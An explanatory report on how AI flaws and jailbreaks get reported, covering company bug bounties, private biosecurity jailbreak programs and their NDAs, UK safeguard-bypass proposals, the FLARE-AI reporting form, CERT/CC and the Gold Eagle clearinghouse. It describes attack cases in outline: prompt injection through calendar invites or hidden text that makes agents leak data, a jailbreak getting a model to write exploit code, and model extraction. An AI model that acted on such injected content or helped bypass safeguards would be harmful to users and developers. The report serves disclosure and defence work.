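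Anthropic asks people to email safety issues to modelbugbounty@anthropic.com, but its separate disclosure policy gives usersafety@anthropic.com for the same purpose. Both addresses may reach the right team, but a researcher with an urgent finding can't tell which is better. Reports sent to either address don't get a case thread, though a much less serious bug in Anthropic's website would.

HackerOne can accept jailbreak reports, even from the public, when a customer wants them. According to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic invites vetted researchers to report there under a confidentiality agreement. In 2026 Anthropic also launched a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit to this program without a confidentiality agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic,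 and tell other affected developers. The program pays nothing and covers only one kind of harm. They attribute its openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly gotten access to Fable 5 suspended over its cyber capabilities within days of the model's release.

Google's AI reward program covers both security and abuse problems, so researchers do not have to decide between the two. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, the program's highest priorities are harmful actions by an AI system and leaks of sensitive data. For example, a calendar invitation might manipulate the recipient's AI assistant into doing something the recipient never intended. Google also pays for reports of ways to steal a model's parameters or block other people's access to an AI service. Rewards depend on the product's importance and go up to $20,000. Google does not pay for reports of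 hallucinations or of jailbreaks that produce forbidden content, and it prefers that people report content problems through its feedback buttons.

The table shows where a researcher would take the same finding at each company.

| Finding | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI product reveals data that the user has no permission to see | Security Bug Bounty | HackerOne bounty | AI reward program |
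| Hidden text makes an agent leak its user's data | Safety Bug Bounty | HackerOne bounty if the fault is in Anthropic's code; the rules do not name this case | AI reward program |
| A jailbreak produces dangerous instructions | Private campaigns, by application | Email, a private program, or the open program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Feedback button |
| A chatbot invents facts | Web form, under the 2024 rules | Outside the bounty | Feedback button |

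All three companies have extended their bug bounties to AI flaws that resemble conventional attacks, with an intruder and a victim. They have been much slower to open public, paid programs for flaws in model outputs.

### UK proposals for safeguard bypasses

*From bugs to bypasses*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) produced in September 2025, explores how far methods for disclosing software vulnerabilities can be used for AI safeguards. A safeguard bypass is a way around the measures meant to prevent misuse of a model, such as a jailbreak.

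Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies proposed principles for two kinds of program, Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. The names follow the usual distinction between paid and unpaid reporting. The proposals drew on the NCSC's research and on AISI's experience of evaluating safeguards. AISI had also helped judge the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a competition in which people tried to get AI agents to break their rules.

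Before opening a program, a developer needs mature procedures for managing security and handling disclosures. The agencies warned that reported bypasses might otherwise be mishandled. This matters more for jailbreaks than for many software bugs. A company that invites jailbreaks but cannot deal with them accumulates working attacks on its own product, and the people who reported them may eventually lose patience and publish them.

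Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* sets out the main principles. The developer should define the scope clearly so that participants know what counts as success. Before the program starts, it should review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds, which also avoids paying outsiders to rediscover them. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing. An ID attached to a conversation could let staff retrieve the exact exchange instead of reconstructing it from screenshots.

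The NCSC and AISI thought such programs could keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage researchers to disclose bypasses responsibly. They also warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that having a program does not automatically make a model safer. In comments that Rowe published, Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, similarly said that disclosure was not enough by itself because defenses also have to keep up with attackers.

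The agencies left several difficult questions open, including what incentives participants need, how to judge severity when the deployment is unknown, and how public a program should be. They also asked whether companies could work together on attacks that transfer between models. Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program partly addresses how public a program should be. It resembles the unpaid programs the agencies described, and Anthropic announced it with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. However, an unpaid program for one model and one kind of harm is little evidence of whether a developer could handle a paid program covering all models and harms.

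### What the platforms would have to change

Experience so far suggests five changes. Platforms can make some of them, but others depend on the AI companies that write each program's rules.

- Programs should accept reports because of the harm they demonstrate, even when nobody has broken into anything. Bugcrowd recommends this, and Cohen's submission to the UK government cites an earlier example, Twitter's bounty for algorithmic bias. Without a wider scope, a biased image generator has no place on the platform however good the evidence against it. A wider scope also needs clearer limits, or triage staff will spend their time on rude jokes and isolated mistakes. The Effective Altruism Forum essay suggests that companies publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports with the reasons for each decision. This would make OpenAI's case-by-case clause much easier to use.

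- Cases need more possible outcomes than "fixed". A developer may respond to a valid report by adjusting a filter, adding examples to the next training run or changing the documentation. It may also confirm the flaw and decide to live with it. OpenAI's 2024 rules promised credit only to the first person whose report led to a change in code or configuration, so a report that improved the training data might have earned nothing. Anthropic already pays a discretionary $100 for reports that lead it to describe a security risk in its documentation. Platforms could give each of these results its own status. They could also attach repeat reports to the original case as further evidence, because independent reports of an intermittent failure help to show that it is real.

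- The people who make the first check need expertise in the harm concerned. A security analyst can tell whether an agent sent a file to a stranger. The same analyst may be unable to tell whether a model's chemistry instructions would work, or whether a set of biased answers is a fair sample. Platforms could hire specialists or send such cases straight to outside experts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent body use specialists to check dangerous outputs in this way. Specialists are expensive, and the UK agencies' warning about the work of triage applies with particular force here. The Effective Altruism Forum essay suggests using language models to grade submissions and save staff time, though a developer would still need people to check the most serious cases.

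- Dangerous material should stay out of the ordinary case thread. Bounty rules generally demand enough detail to reproduce a problem, and for a jailbreak this can mean a working attack together with the harmful text it produced. Everyone with access to the case could then read both. A platform could store this material separately and let only named specialists open it, while other staff see a summary. Companies could also limit what reporters collect in the first place. Anthropic tells security researchers to exploit a vulnerability no further than they need to prove it exists, and the same rule would suit harmful outputs. A fixed set of test questions would help too. OpenAI uses a predefined challenge in its biology program, which gives participants a clear target and less reason to explore further.

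- A reporter should be able to send one report to several companies. The old text of Anthropic's disclosure program asked researchers to submit a separate report to each affected organization, which leaves them to repeat the work and manage several publication dates. Anthropic's current rules allow researchers to report similar vulnerabilities elsewhere, but also ask them not to reveal any details to a third party without written confirmation. A cautious researcher might hesitate over how these rules apply to a jailbreak that works on two companies' models. A platform could ask at submission which other developers the flaw affects, open a linked case for each of its customers among them, and help them agree on a publication date. It could do this only for its own customers, however. OpenAI's bounties are on Bugcrowd, Anthropic's is on HackerOne and Google runs its own, so a report that concerned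 all three would still need somebody to carry it between them.

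## Programs open only to vetted researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic pay their largest safety rewards only to researchers they have approved in advance. Both run private bounties for universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons. OpenAI offers $50,000 for such a jailbreak, while its public Safety Bug Bounty launched with a maximum of $7,500.

The two main arguments for restricting who may report are that some reports contain material few people should see, and that machine-written reports now take so much time to read that genuine ones have to wait.

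### The biological-risk bounties

To join OpenAI's biosafety bounty program, researchers submit a short application with their name, affiliation and experience. They need a ChatGPT account and must sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Under the April terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the NDA covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. OpenAI invited biology testers it already trusted and also considered new applicants. It offered $25,000 to the first researcher who used a single prompt to get GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation, with smaller awards possible for partial successes. In July OpenAI doubled the reward and added GPT-5.6.

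Anthropic also reviews applications as they arrive. It gives accepted researchers a set of harmful biology questions and free access to its latest model with the current filters. They may use the model only for authorized testing. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

Participants may say publicly that Anthropic's program exists and that they belong to it. Without the company's permission, they may not reveal the questions, details of the filters, the models they tested or who else took part. They also may not reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish whatever participants submit.

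### What vetting protects

Participants in these programs try to get dangerous biological information out of a model, and a successful report may contain some of it. The test questions are also sensitive because they show what the company most wants to block. Vetting limits who receives those questions. It should also help staff tell authorized testers from attackers, whose activity would otherwise look much the same in the company's logs.

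Anthropic (2025) kept an earlier bounty invite-only so that it could give participants timely feedback, and it says the NDA protects the program's confidentiality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds the broader aim of having the company and its safety partners find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious actors can use them. OpenAI's July announcement does not explain why participants must sign an NDA.

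These are good reasons to vet people before giving them the questions and encouraging them to attack a model, but much weaker reasons to refuse a report from someone who has already found a jailbreak. That person has the dangerous material whether or not the company accepts the report, and refusing it only leaves the flaw open for longer. The company can handle the risk by limiting which staff may open the report.

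### The flood of machine-written reports

The argument about volume comes mostly from ordinary software. GitHub, a code-hosting site with more than 180 million developers, runs its bug bounty on HackerOne. Earlier in 2026 GitHub wrote that submissions had grown significantly across the industry over the past year, partly because AI tools had made it easier to start looking for bugs. Legitimate reports had increased, but so had reports with no real security impact, including some that described attacks that did not hold up under scrutiny and others that covered problems GitHub's rules already excluded. Some companies had closed their programs entirely.

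GitHub responded by requiring a working demonstration with every report. It still welcomes findings made with AI if the researchers have checked them, and it asks for short reports because AI-generated filler makes the finding hard to spot. For minor problems that lead only to a code or documentation fix, GitHub now gives merchandise instead of money.

In July, with its queue still growing, GitHub (2026) announced a permanent, invitation-only VIP program alongside its public one. VIP researchers get faster responses, closer contact with GitHub's engineers and three to four times the pay. Researchers qualify by reaching any one of the totals in the last column.

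| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

By 2023, GitHub had been inviting selected researchers to a private program for five years. The entry criteria it published that June included earnings of at least $20,000 (GitHub, 2023). The bigger change in 2026 was to the public rewards. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), they fell by at least half at every level. A critical finding previously earned from $20,000 to more than $30,000.

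GitHub also set a minimum Signal, a HackerOne score that reflects how a researcher's earlier reports turned out. Researchers below the minimum can submit up to four reports while they build a record. GitHub did not say in either announcement how many reports it receives or what share are valid, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the problem is or how much of it is due to AI.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, went further and ended their bug bounty in January 2026 because they were getting too many worthless AI-written reports. In a talk covered by LWN, a free software news site, lead developer Daniel Stenberg described other measures he had tried. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming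 helped somewhat, but not enough.

Then curl (2026) stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the month of July. The maintainers paused the HackerOne form and ignored emailed reports, which they had already been refusing, partly because these were hard to track and partly because they made it harder to publish the whole exchange afterwards. In curl's *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the month "fine" and the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers clearly felt they lost little by not reading reports, but a quiet month doesn't prove that the pause was safe, since a serious bug that somebody found in July might have stayed unfixed until August.

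### Valsorda's argument and AI flaws

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, offers a reason why maintainers might feel this way. Filippo Valsorda is a professional open-source maintainer who once led the security team for Google's Go programming language. He used to teach new team members that they could ignore an ordinary bug report but not a vulnerability report. The reporter of a vulnerability offered a rare insight and kept it secret while the team prepared a fix. In return, the team owed the reporter a quick reply, an investigation and public credit.

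Valsorda thinks language models have undermined this arrangement. He considers them as good as almost any security researcher, and both maintainers and attackers can run them. A maintainer can use one to generate a list of possible bugs, with about as many false alarms as the inbox contains. The hard part is telling which bugs are real, and strangers can't help much because maintainers have no reason to trust their checking. Secrecy also matters less when attackers can find the same bugs with their own models. Valsorda gives no figures. He reached this view with some discomfort, having argued only days earlier that curl's pause went too far.

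Valsorda makes an exception for outsiders whom the maintainers already trust. This is a good argument for a program like GitHub's VIP tier, where researchers earn trust through earlier reports. But he is writing about software bugs, and his argument only partly applies to AI flaws.

His point about scarcity applies to some models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. The developers could run the same search themselves, with better access and no risk of a ban. Another report adds little once they know of a hundred such jailbreaks.

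Jailbreaks seem to be much rarer in better-protected models. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a week in February 2025 when 339 participants tried to get past Claude's safeguards on chemical, biological and nuclear topics in more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams won a total of $55,000, one of them for a universal jailbreak. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. OpenAI's $50,000 reward suggests that the company does not expect to find every universal jailbreak itself.

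Valsorda's point about checking applies even more strongly to AI. A programmer can often confirm a software bug by running the demonstration and watching the program crash, but confirming an AI flaw may require a biologist or, as at DEF CON, a fair sample of the model's answers.

Secrecy matters a great deal for the most dangerous AI flaws. Publishing the details of a software bug does users little harm once they have installed a fix, but instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them. Until a published jailbreak is fixed, anyone can paste it into a chat window without understanding why it works. Anthropic's draft severity scale includes a score for how easily attackers could obtain a jailbreak, which is highest if the jailbreak is already public and lowest if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential.

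Some AI flaws are also found only when people use a product in their own lives. Automated testing could easily miss the kind of harmful advice ChatGPT gave after its April 2025 update. Ordinary users have information about such flaws that the developer lacks, and they could not report it through a program open only to security specialists.

### Researchers outside the private programs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that researchers whom a private program rejects, or who refuse to sign its NDA, have no safe way to report a biological jailbreak. They cannot responsibly post it on social media, because attackers could use it before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that, in their experience, getting a finding to the right team has required personal contacts, which most independent researchers don't have.

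They overstate the problem at Anthropic. In May 2025 the company began accepting reports of universal biological jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public platforms. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form for submitting universal biological jailbreaks, with no mention of an application or an NDA. The company also accepts jailbreak reports by email.

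It is less clear that these routes are safe for the reporter. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its disclosure policy in good faith, a commitment known as a *safe harbor*. But that policy doesn't cover adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, even though Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports in the same document. Someone who broke the usage rules to find a jailbreak can't be sure the promise applies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise the same concern about AI developers in general.

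Outsiders have fewer options at OpenAI, whose public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. A rejected applicant might still be able to use the web form named in the company's 2024 rules, but would not have the reward or the agreed testing rules of a private program.

The NDAs also make it harder to report a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Suppose a participant in Anthropic's biology program finds one that also works on ChatGPT. Anthropic's terms, read literally, forbid the researcher from telling OpenAI without express consent. If the researcher has also joined OpenAI's program, its NDA may cover the same finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the situation legally ambiguous.

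Anthropic already promises never to restrict researchers who report ordinary security vulnerabilities to other companies, and it could make the same promise in its biology program. Developers can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

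Anthropic's ban on discussing jailbreaks it has already fixed is the hardest restriction to justify. The ban has no end date, whereas coordinated disclosure normally keeps a flaw secret for a few months. There is a case for withholding the exact wording of an old prompt, which might help someone devise a new jailbreak, but there is much less reason to stop a researcher from telling the public that a universal jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the NDAs do more to protect companies' reputations than to protect the public. Under their proposal, researchers would still have to keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also notify governments and other affected developers.

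NDAs may discourage some capable people from applying. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave also quote a forum user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". It is unclear from a few critical comments how many experts stay away, but the possible harm is serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to Anthropic's own warning that a malicious researcher without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

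### Anthropic's open program for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic has treated jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks differently from other jailbreaks since a dispute over a single report. It released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

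The company later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and concluded that the Amazon method had exposed only routine defensive work. It also trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks.

Anthropic said the episode showed the need for a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. While working on one with other companies, it opened a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and began setting up a team to monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock.

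Anthropic's two announcements confirm that security researchers can submit potential cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, but do not mention an NDA, payment or publication. The evidence for the program's open terms, including the lack of an NDA, is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.

Anthropic announced the program on the day the controls ended, which supports the two writers' view that outside pressure made the company more open about cyber jailbreaks. The type of harm may also have mattered. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of software vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. There is no comparably quick fix for biological weapons. This difference could justify tighter control of biological outputs, but it does not explain why a researcher should need permission to mention a jailbreak that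 no longer works.

### Ways to keep a public channel open

A company can run a public program alongside a private one and admit people to the private program based on what they report publicly. GitHub does this, and anyone who reports one critical bug qualifies for its VIP program. OpenAI asks applicants about their affiliation and experience, which may favor people at established institutions over someone who has found a serious flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic could admit anyone who submits a confirmed universal jailbreak through a public form and pay for that first report.

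GitHub now pays public researchers at most a third of what VIPs earn for a critical finding. If newcomers decide that the reward is too small to justify the work, the private program will eventually run short of recruits.

Reputation requirements can reduce the number of careless reports, but they suit AI flaws less well than software bugs. A biologist who notices that a model gives dangerous advice probably has no HackerOne record. Experienced researchers may also hesitate to report unusual AI flaws, because a rejected report can lower their reputation score and the rules on AI are often unclear. For example, hidden instructions in a document can take over an AI tool that reads it, but GitHub generally considers the result the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the tool that document.

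Submission caps are fairer to newcomers. A limit of four reports doesn't hinder someone who has found one serious flaw, but it stops a careless user from sending fifty. As Stenberg found with bans, people can get around such limits by opening new accounts. Identity checks would make this harder, but they would also reduce reporters' privacy. Caps would be a mistake for feedback buttons, where developers learn from the number of similar complaints.

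Closing the reporting channel for a month, as curl did, is a poor option for a company that runs a powerful model. A jailbreak can be dangerous from the day someone finds it, and the company is often the only one that can block it. Round-the-clock monitoring makes more sense for the most serious reports, although it costs much more.

A public form for a narrow class of serious flaws, such as the one Anthropic has offered for universal biological jailbreaks, would keep out most complaints about rude or mistaken answers. Reporters would not need to see the company's secret questions or send harmful output. Staff could try each reported method on their own questions and quickly reject it if the model refused to answer. They would need a biologist only to assess the methods that worked.

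## One report for many recipients: shared forms and independent coordinators

A jailbreak that works on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini concerns three companies, each with its own reporting rules. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organizations might spend a day or more filling out forms.

With a shared form, the researcher writes the report once and sends copies to every recipient. The researcher still has to answer each company's questions and agree on a publication date with all of them. An independent coordinator takes over that work too, and can look for affected companies the researcher has never heard of. FLARE-AI is a shared form and CERT/CC is a coordinator, and reports can now pass from one to the other.

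### Filling out a FLARE-AI report

FLARE-AI takes reporters through eight steps. They begin with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question ends the submission, and the reporter gets directions to the proper authorities instead. The other two answers determine which of four report types the person fills out. Longpre and colleagues do not spell out the combinations, but the names of the types imply these:

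| Has harm occurred? | Could someone use it maliciously? | Report type |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Security incident |
| Yes | No | Real-world incident |
| No | Yes | Vulnerability |
| No | No | Hazard |

A lawyer reporting that a chatbot invents court cases, for example, would never see questions about an attacker's methods. The lawyer also doesn't need to know what security professionals mean by "vulnerability", because the lawyer's answers determine the report's category.

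The reporter then gives contact details, which are optional, and names the affected product or answers "unknown". The form links to the usage policies of the selected products so that the reporter can point to a rule the system may have broken. An early version labeled this part "Policy violations". Testers thought that sounded as if the reporter were admitting wrongdoing, so the label was changed to "Potential policy violations".

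The categories of harm come next. Longpre and colleagues moved them from the end of the form to before the written description because they help people decide what to describe. Reporters can also upload files and explain each one separately, give steps to reproduce the problem, and say whether they plan to publish. Coordinators and developers consider publication plans critical for deciding what to handle first, but of the 12 systems the team surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked about them.

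FLARE-AI's form has as many as 30 fields, but only six are required. The paper's technical appendix lists these as an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the class of flaw, a description, the categories of impact and the time. CERT/CC's form had 13 required fields, and the form run by MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs attacks on AI, had 15. FLARE-AI's optional fields cover more kinds of information than any of the 12 systems did.

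The short core was a compromise between security researchers, who warned that a long form would put people off, and developers, who wanted enough detail to act on. As a result, a complete FLARE-AI report may still lack steps to reproduce the flaw, in which case the recipient has to ask the reporter for them.

### The file and its recipients

At the last step, the reporter downloads the finished report and chooses who should get it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, so reporters can use it just to write a well-organized report and then email the report themselves.

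The download is a JSON file, a text file in which every piece of information has a label that software can read. A second version, JSON-LD, also records how the pieces relate to each other. For example, it identifies "GPT-3.5-Turbo" as a software application, with a version and a link to the developer's page, while ordinary JSON stores the name only as a string of characters. This lets a database match the entry with other reports on the same model. Longpre and colleagues took common labels such as "author" from Schema.org, a vocabulary many websites already use, and wrote their own for matters specific to AI.

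The form can also use the labels to suggest recipients. If the reporter selects a particular model, the form adds its developer to the list. It suggests CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities and incident databases for harms that have already happened. The reporter can change the list before sending anything. Software can also convert the report into the formats that recipients use, including those of CERT/CC and the AI Vulnerability Database. The design gives developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information.

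### A worked example

Longpre and colleagues publish a sample report about model extraction, in which the reporter recovered part of a commercial model's parameters by sending it queries. The table restates the report's main entries in plain language.

| Part of the report | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Affected system | OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Opening questions | Harm has occurred; malicious use is possible; no child sexual abuse material |
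| Description | The reporter recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and measured how accurate the copy was |
| Severity and prevalence | High; uncommon |
| Harm | Loss of proprietary information, affecting developers and organizations |
| What an attacker needs | The ability to send queries to the model, with no inside access |
| Policy at stake | The expectation that a model's parameters stay secret, and possibly the terms of service |
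| How the reporter found it | Testing, as an independent observer |
| Evidence | A method for reproducing the result, with code |
| Disclosure plan | Within 30 days, through OpenAI and a general AI flaw database |

An analyst at OpenAI could quickly learn from this that the flaw exposes trade secrets, that an ordinary customer could exploit it, and that there are at most 30 days to respond, rather than the 90 customary in software. A bare email might have left out all three points.

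The example also has some problems that a form can't prevent. The system field names GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description reports results for ada and babbage, so an engineer who relied on the label could start with the wrong model. The reporter also answered that harm had already occurred, although testing revealed the flaw and the report mentions no attack by anyone else. Many people would call this a vulnerability, though one could argue that taking the parameters in itself harmed OpenAI. The answer affects who hears about the flaw, since a report of actual harm may go to the incident databases.

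The sample names only one developer. If another company's interface exposed the same information, that company would hear of the flaw only if the reporter thought to name that company too, or if someone else noticed that its interface had the same flaw.

### FLARE-AI's status

Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI as a demo on July 1, 2026. Anyone could complete the form and get a list of suggested recipients, but only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly. Their paper describes a much larger system, with dozens of possible recipients and automatic status updates from them, but they wrote that they were still building these connections. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the project as early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to engage with it.

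There is little evidence so far on whether the form improves reporting. The prototype trials exposed confusing terms and missing options, but Longpre and colleagues left to future research questions such as whether FLARE-AI raises the number of reports or speeds up triage. The number of reports would be a poor measure of success, because it will almost certainly rise if people can send one report to ten companies with a few clicks. Better measures would be how many of those reports the recipients confirm and act on, and whether they do so sooner than with reports from their own forms.

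### CERT/CC and VINCE

CERT/CC coordinated software vulnerabilities by email for decades before it introduced VINCE in 2020. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm K&L Gates, describes VINCE as a common platform where reporters, vendors and coordinators can deal with each other directly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also uses VINCE for its own disclosure program.

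CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* says the agency learns of vulnerabilities through direct reports, its own analysis and monitoring of public sources. To decide which to handle first, CISA and CERT/CC use a shared method that sorts vulnerabilities by urgency without giving them a numerical score. CISA aims to disclose at the same time as the vendors and the reporter. If one vendor published early, attackers could use its announcement to attack customers of vendors that had no fix yet.

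This arrangement needs some adjustment for AI. A company can change a filter on its own servers without revealing much about the flaw, so developers of hosted models don't have to wait for each other before fixing a jailbreak. But if the jailbreak works on four companies' models, publication of the details has to wait until all four have dealt with it.

Greg Strom, an engineer at the Software Engineering Institute, built the connection that sends FLARE-AI reports to VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University, staff from CERT/CC and the institute's AI security team review the reports in VINCE and can issue a CVE number and publish a vulnerability note, a public advisory for everyone who uses the product.

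Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI security team and advised the FLARE-AI project, points out that a person who notices a problem in one model isn't checking whether other vendors' systems share it. The institute's staff can check. In the model-extraction example, they could ask other developers whether their interfaces expose similar information, even though the reporter named only OpenAI.

CERT/CC had already handled AI cases, and in 2024 its staff published a report on the lessons of coordinating disclosure for machine learning systems. Longpre and colleagues cite the report as a sign that coordinators had begun to include AI vulnerabilities in their regular work. They think people who report AI flaws do not yet make full use of these coordinators.

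But FLARE-AI accepts a much wider range of problems than CERT/CC, whose scope Longpre and colleagues list as vulnerabilities only. The hijacked email assistant, which lets an attacker steal a victim's data, is a natural case for CERT/CC. Anyone can also use the form to report the biased image generator, but that report would more likely go to the developer and an incident database, with nobody responsible for contacting other companies or arranging a disclosure date.

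Competitors might trust the Software Engineering Institute with their secrets partly because it is a federally funded research center, which must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. But its sponsor is the US Department of War, and K&L Gates note that such centers owe their sponsors full disclosure of their affairs. An American developer may be comfortable with that, but a foreign one, such as Mistral, might hesitate to discuss an unfixed flaw with the institute.

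### The proposed clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization that does for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software, and more. They give it four functions.

- It would take in reports all year from users and outside researchers. It would check the identity of everyone who submits one and apply limited confidentiality terms.
- It would grade the reports against a common standard, which it would develop with input from all the leading AI companies.
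- It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that leaves reasonable time for a fix. It would also help companies share defenses, for example by securely hosting data they could use to train their filters.
- After the embargo, it would help researchers publish under their own names and pay them from a fund supported by the companies. It would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks turn up in each model, how severe they are and how long they take to fix.

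Someone with a jailbreak that works on several models would benefit the most, because the organization would be responsible for notifying everyone and no single company could suppress the finding indefinitely.

Shared training data could also be more valuable than a shared report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If so, a company that receives examples from its competitors could block attacks that nobody has yet tried on its own models.

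The funding would need careful design, since the companies would be paying an organization that publishes their failures. A fixed levy for several years would be safer than voluntary contributions, which a company could withdraw if the organization published unfavorable figures about it.

Notifying governments at the same time as companies is also difficult. Companies that remember how Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to export controls may not want officials to see an ungraded report. The clearinghouse could finish a quick assessment before notifying anyone, except where the danger looked immediate. That would delay the warning somewhat but should make an overreaction less likely.

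Barton-Cooper and Gleave see FLARE-AI's connection to CERT/CC as a first step toward their proposal. The connection provides a way to submit reports and a coordinator, but not bounties, a common grading standard or published statistics about each model.

### Gold Eagle

The US government opened its own vulnerability clearinghouse in 2026. President Trump's executive order of June 2 directed the Treasury Department to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The White House (2026) announced its launch as Gold Eagle on July 14. Treasury runs it with CISA and the Department of War.

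"AI" in that phrase refers to how people find the flaws. Gold Eagle is for vulnerabilities in software and networks that researchers increasingly find with AI tools. An ordinary coding error in an AI company's product could fall within its scope, but the order does not mention jailbreaks, biased output or other faults in a model's behavior.

The order asks the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones people find, and help distribute patches in order of priority. Officials want defenders with powerful AI tools to examine as much software as possible instead of wasting effort by all searching the same programs, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) and the outlet's earlier coverage.

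Published accounts differ on how reports reach VINCE. K&L Gates describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and sends selected ones to VINCE for disclosure. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* places Gold Eagle within VINCE. A spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself would take in the reports and use AI to prioritize them for CERT/CC's staff. CISA tells people with a single finding to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

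Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who criticized NDAs, thinks a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checks findings before they reach software maintainers, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. She doubts that CERT/CC has the money for enough analysts, and reports could wait weeks or months if it doesn't. She also thinks Treasury lacks the relationships that CERT/CC and CISA have built with researchers over decades. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for the program. He would rather the government rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships under Trump.

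These critics work in or near the private security industry, and some sell competing services. Dan Lorenc, another expert Cybersecurity Dive interviewed, runs Chainguard, which has started its own coordination project. But the concern about staffing doesn't depend on who raises it. AI can generate and sort reports much faster than people can negotiate with vendors, so faster intake may only move the backlog to CERT/CC.

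### Legal protection for those who share

Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary. Companies that report need to know whether a report could be used against them, and their main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. When its conditions are met, the law shields companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats with the government. It also exempts that information from public records requests and gives companies some protection under antitrust law.

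The protection has been unreliable. The law lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress then revived it through short extensions, with further lapses between them. When Gold Eagle launched, the law was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Wiley Rein's lawyers wrote in early September that a long-term renewal had widespread support, but advised companies to see whether contracts could protect them if the law expired.

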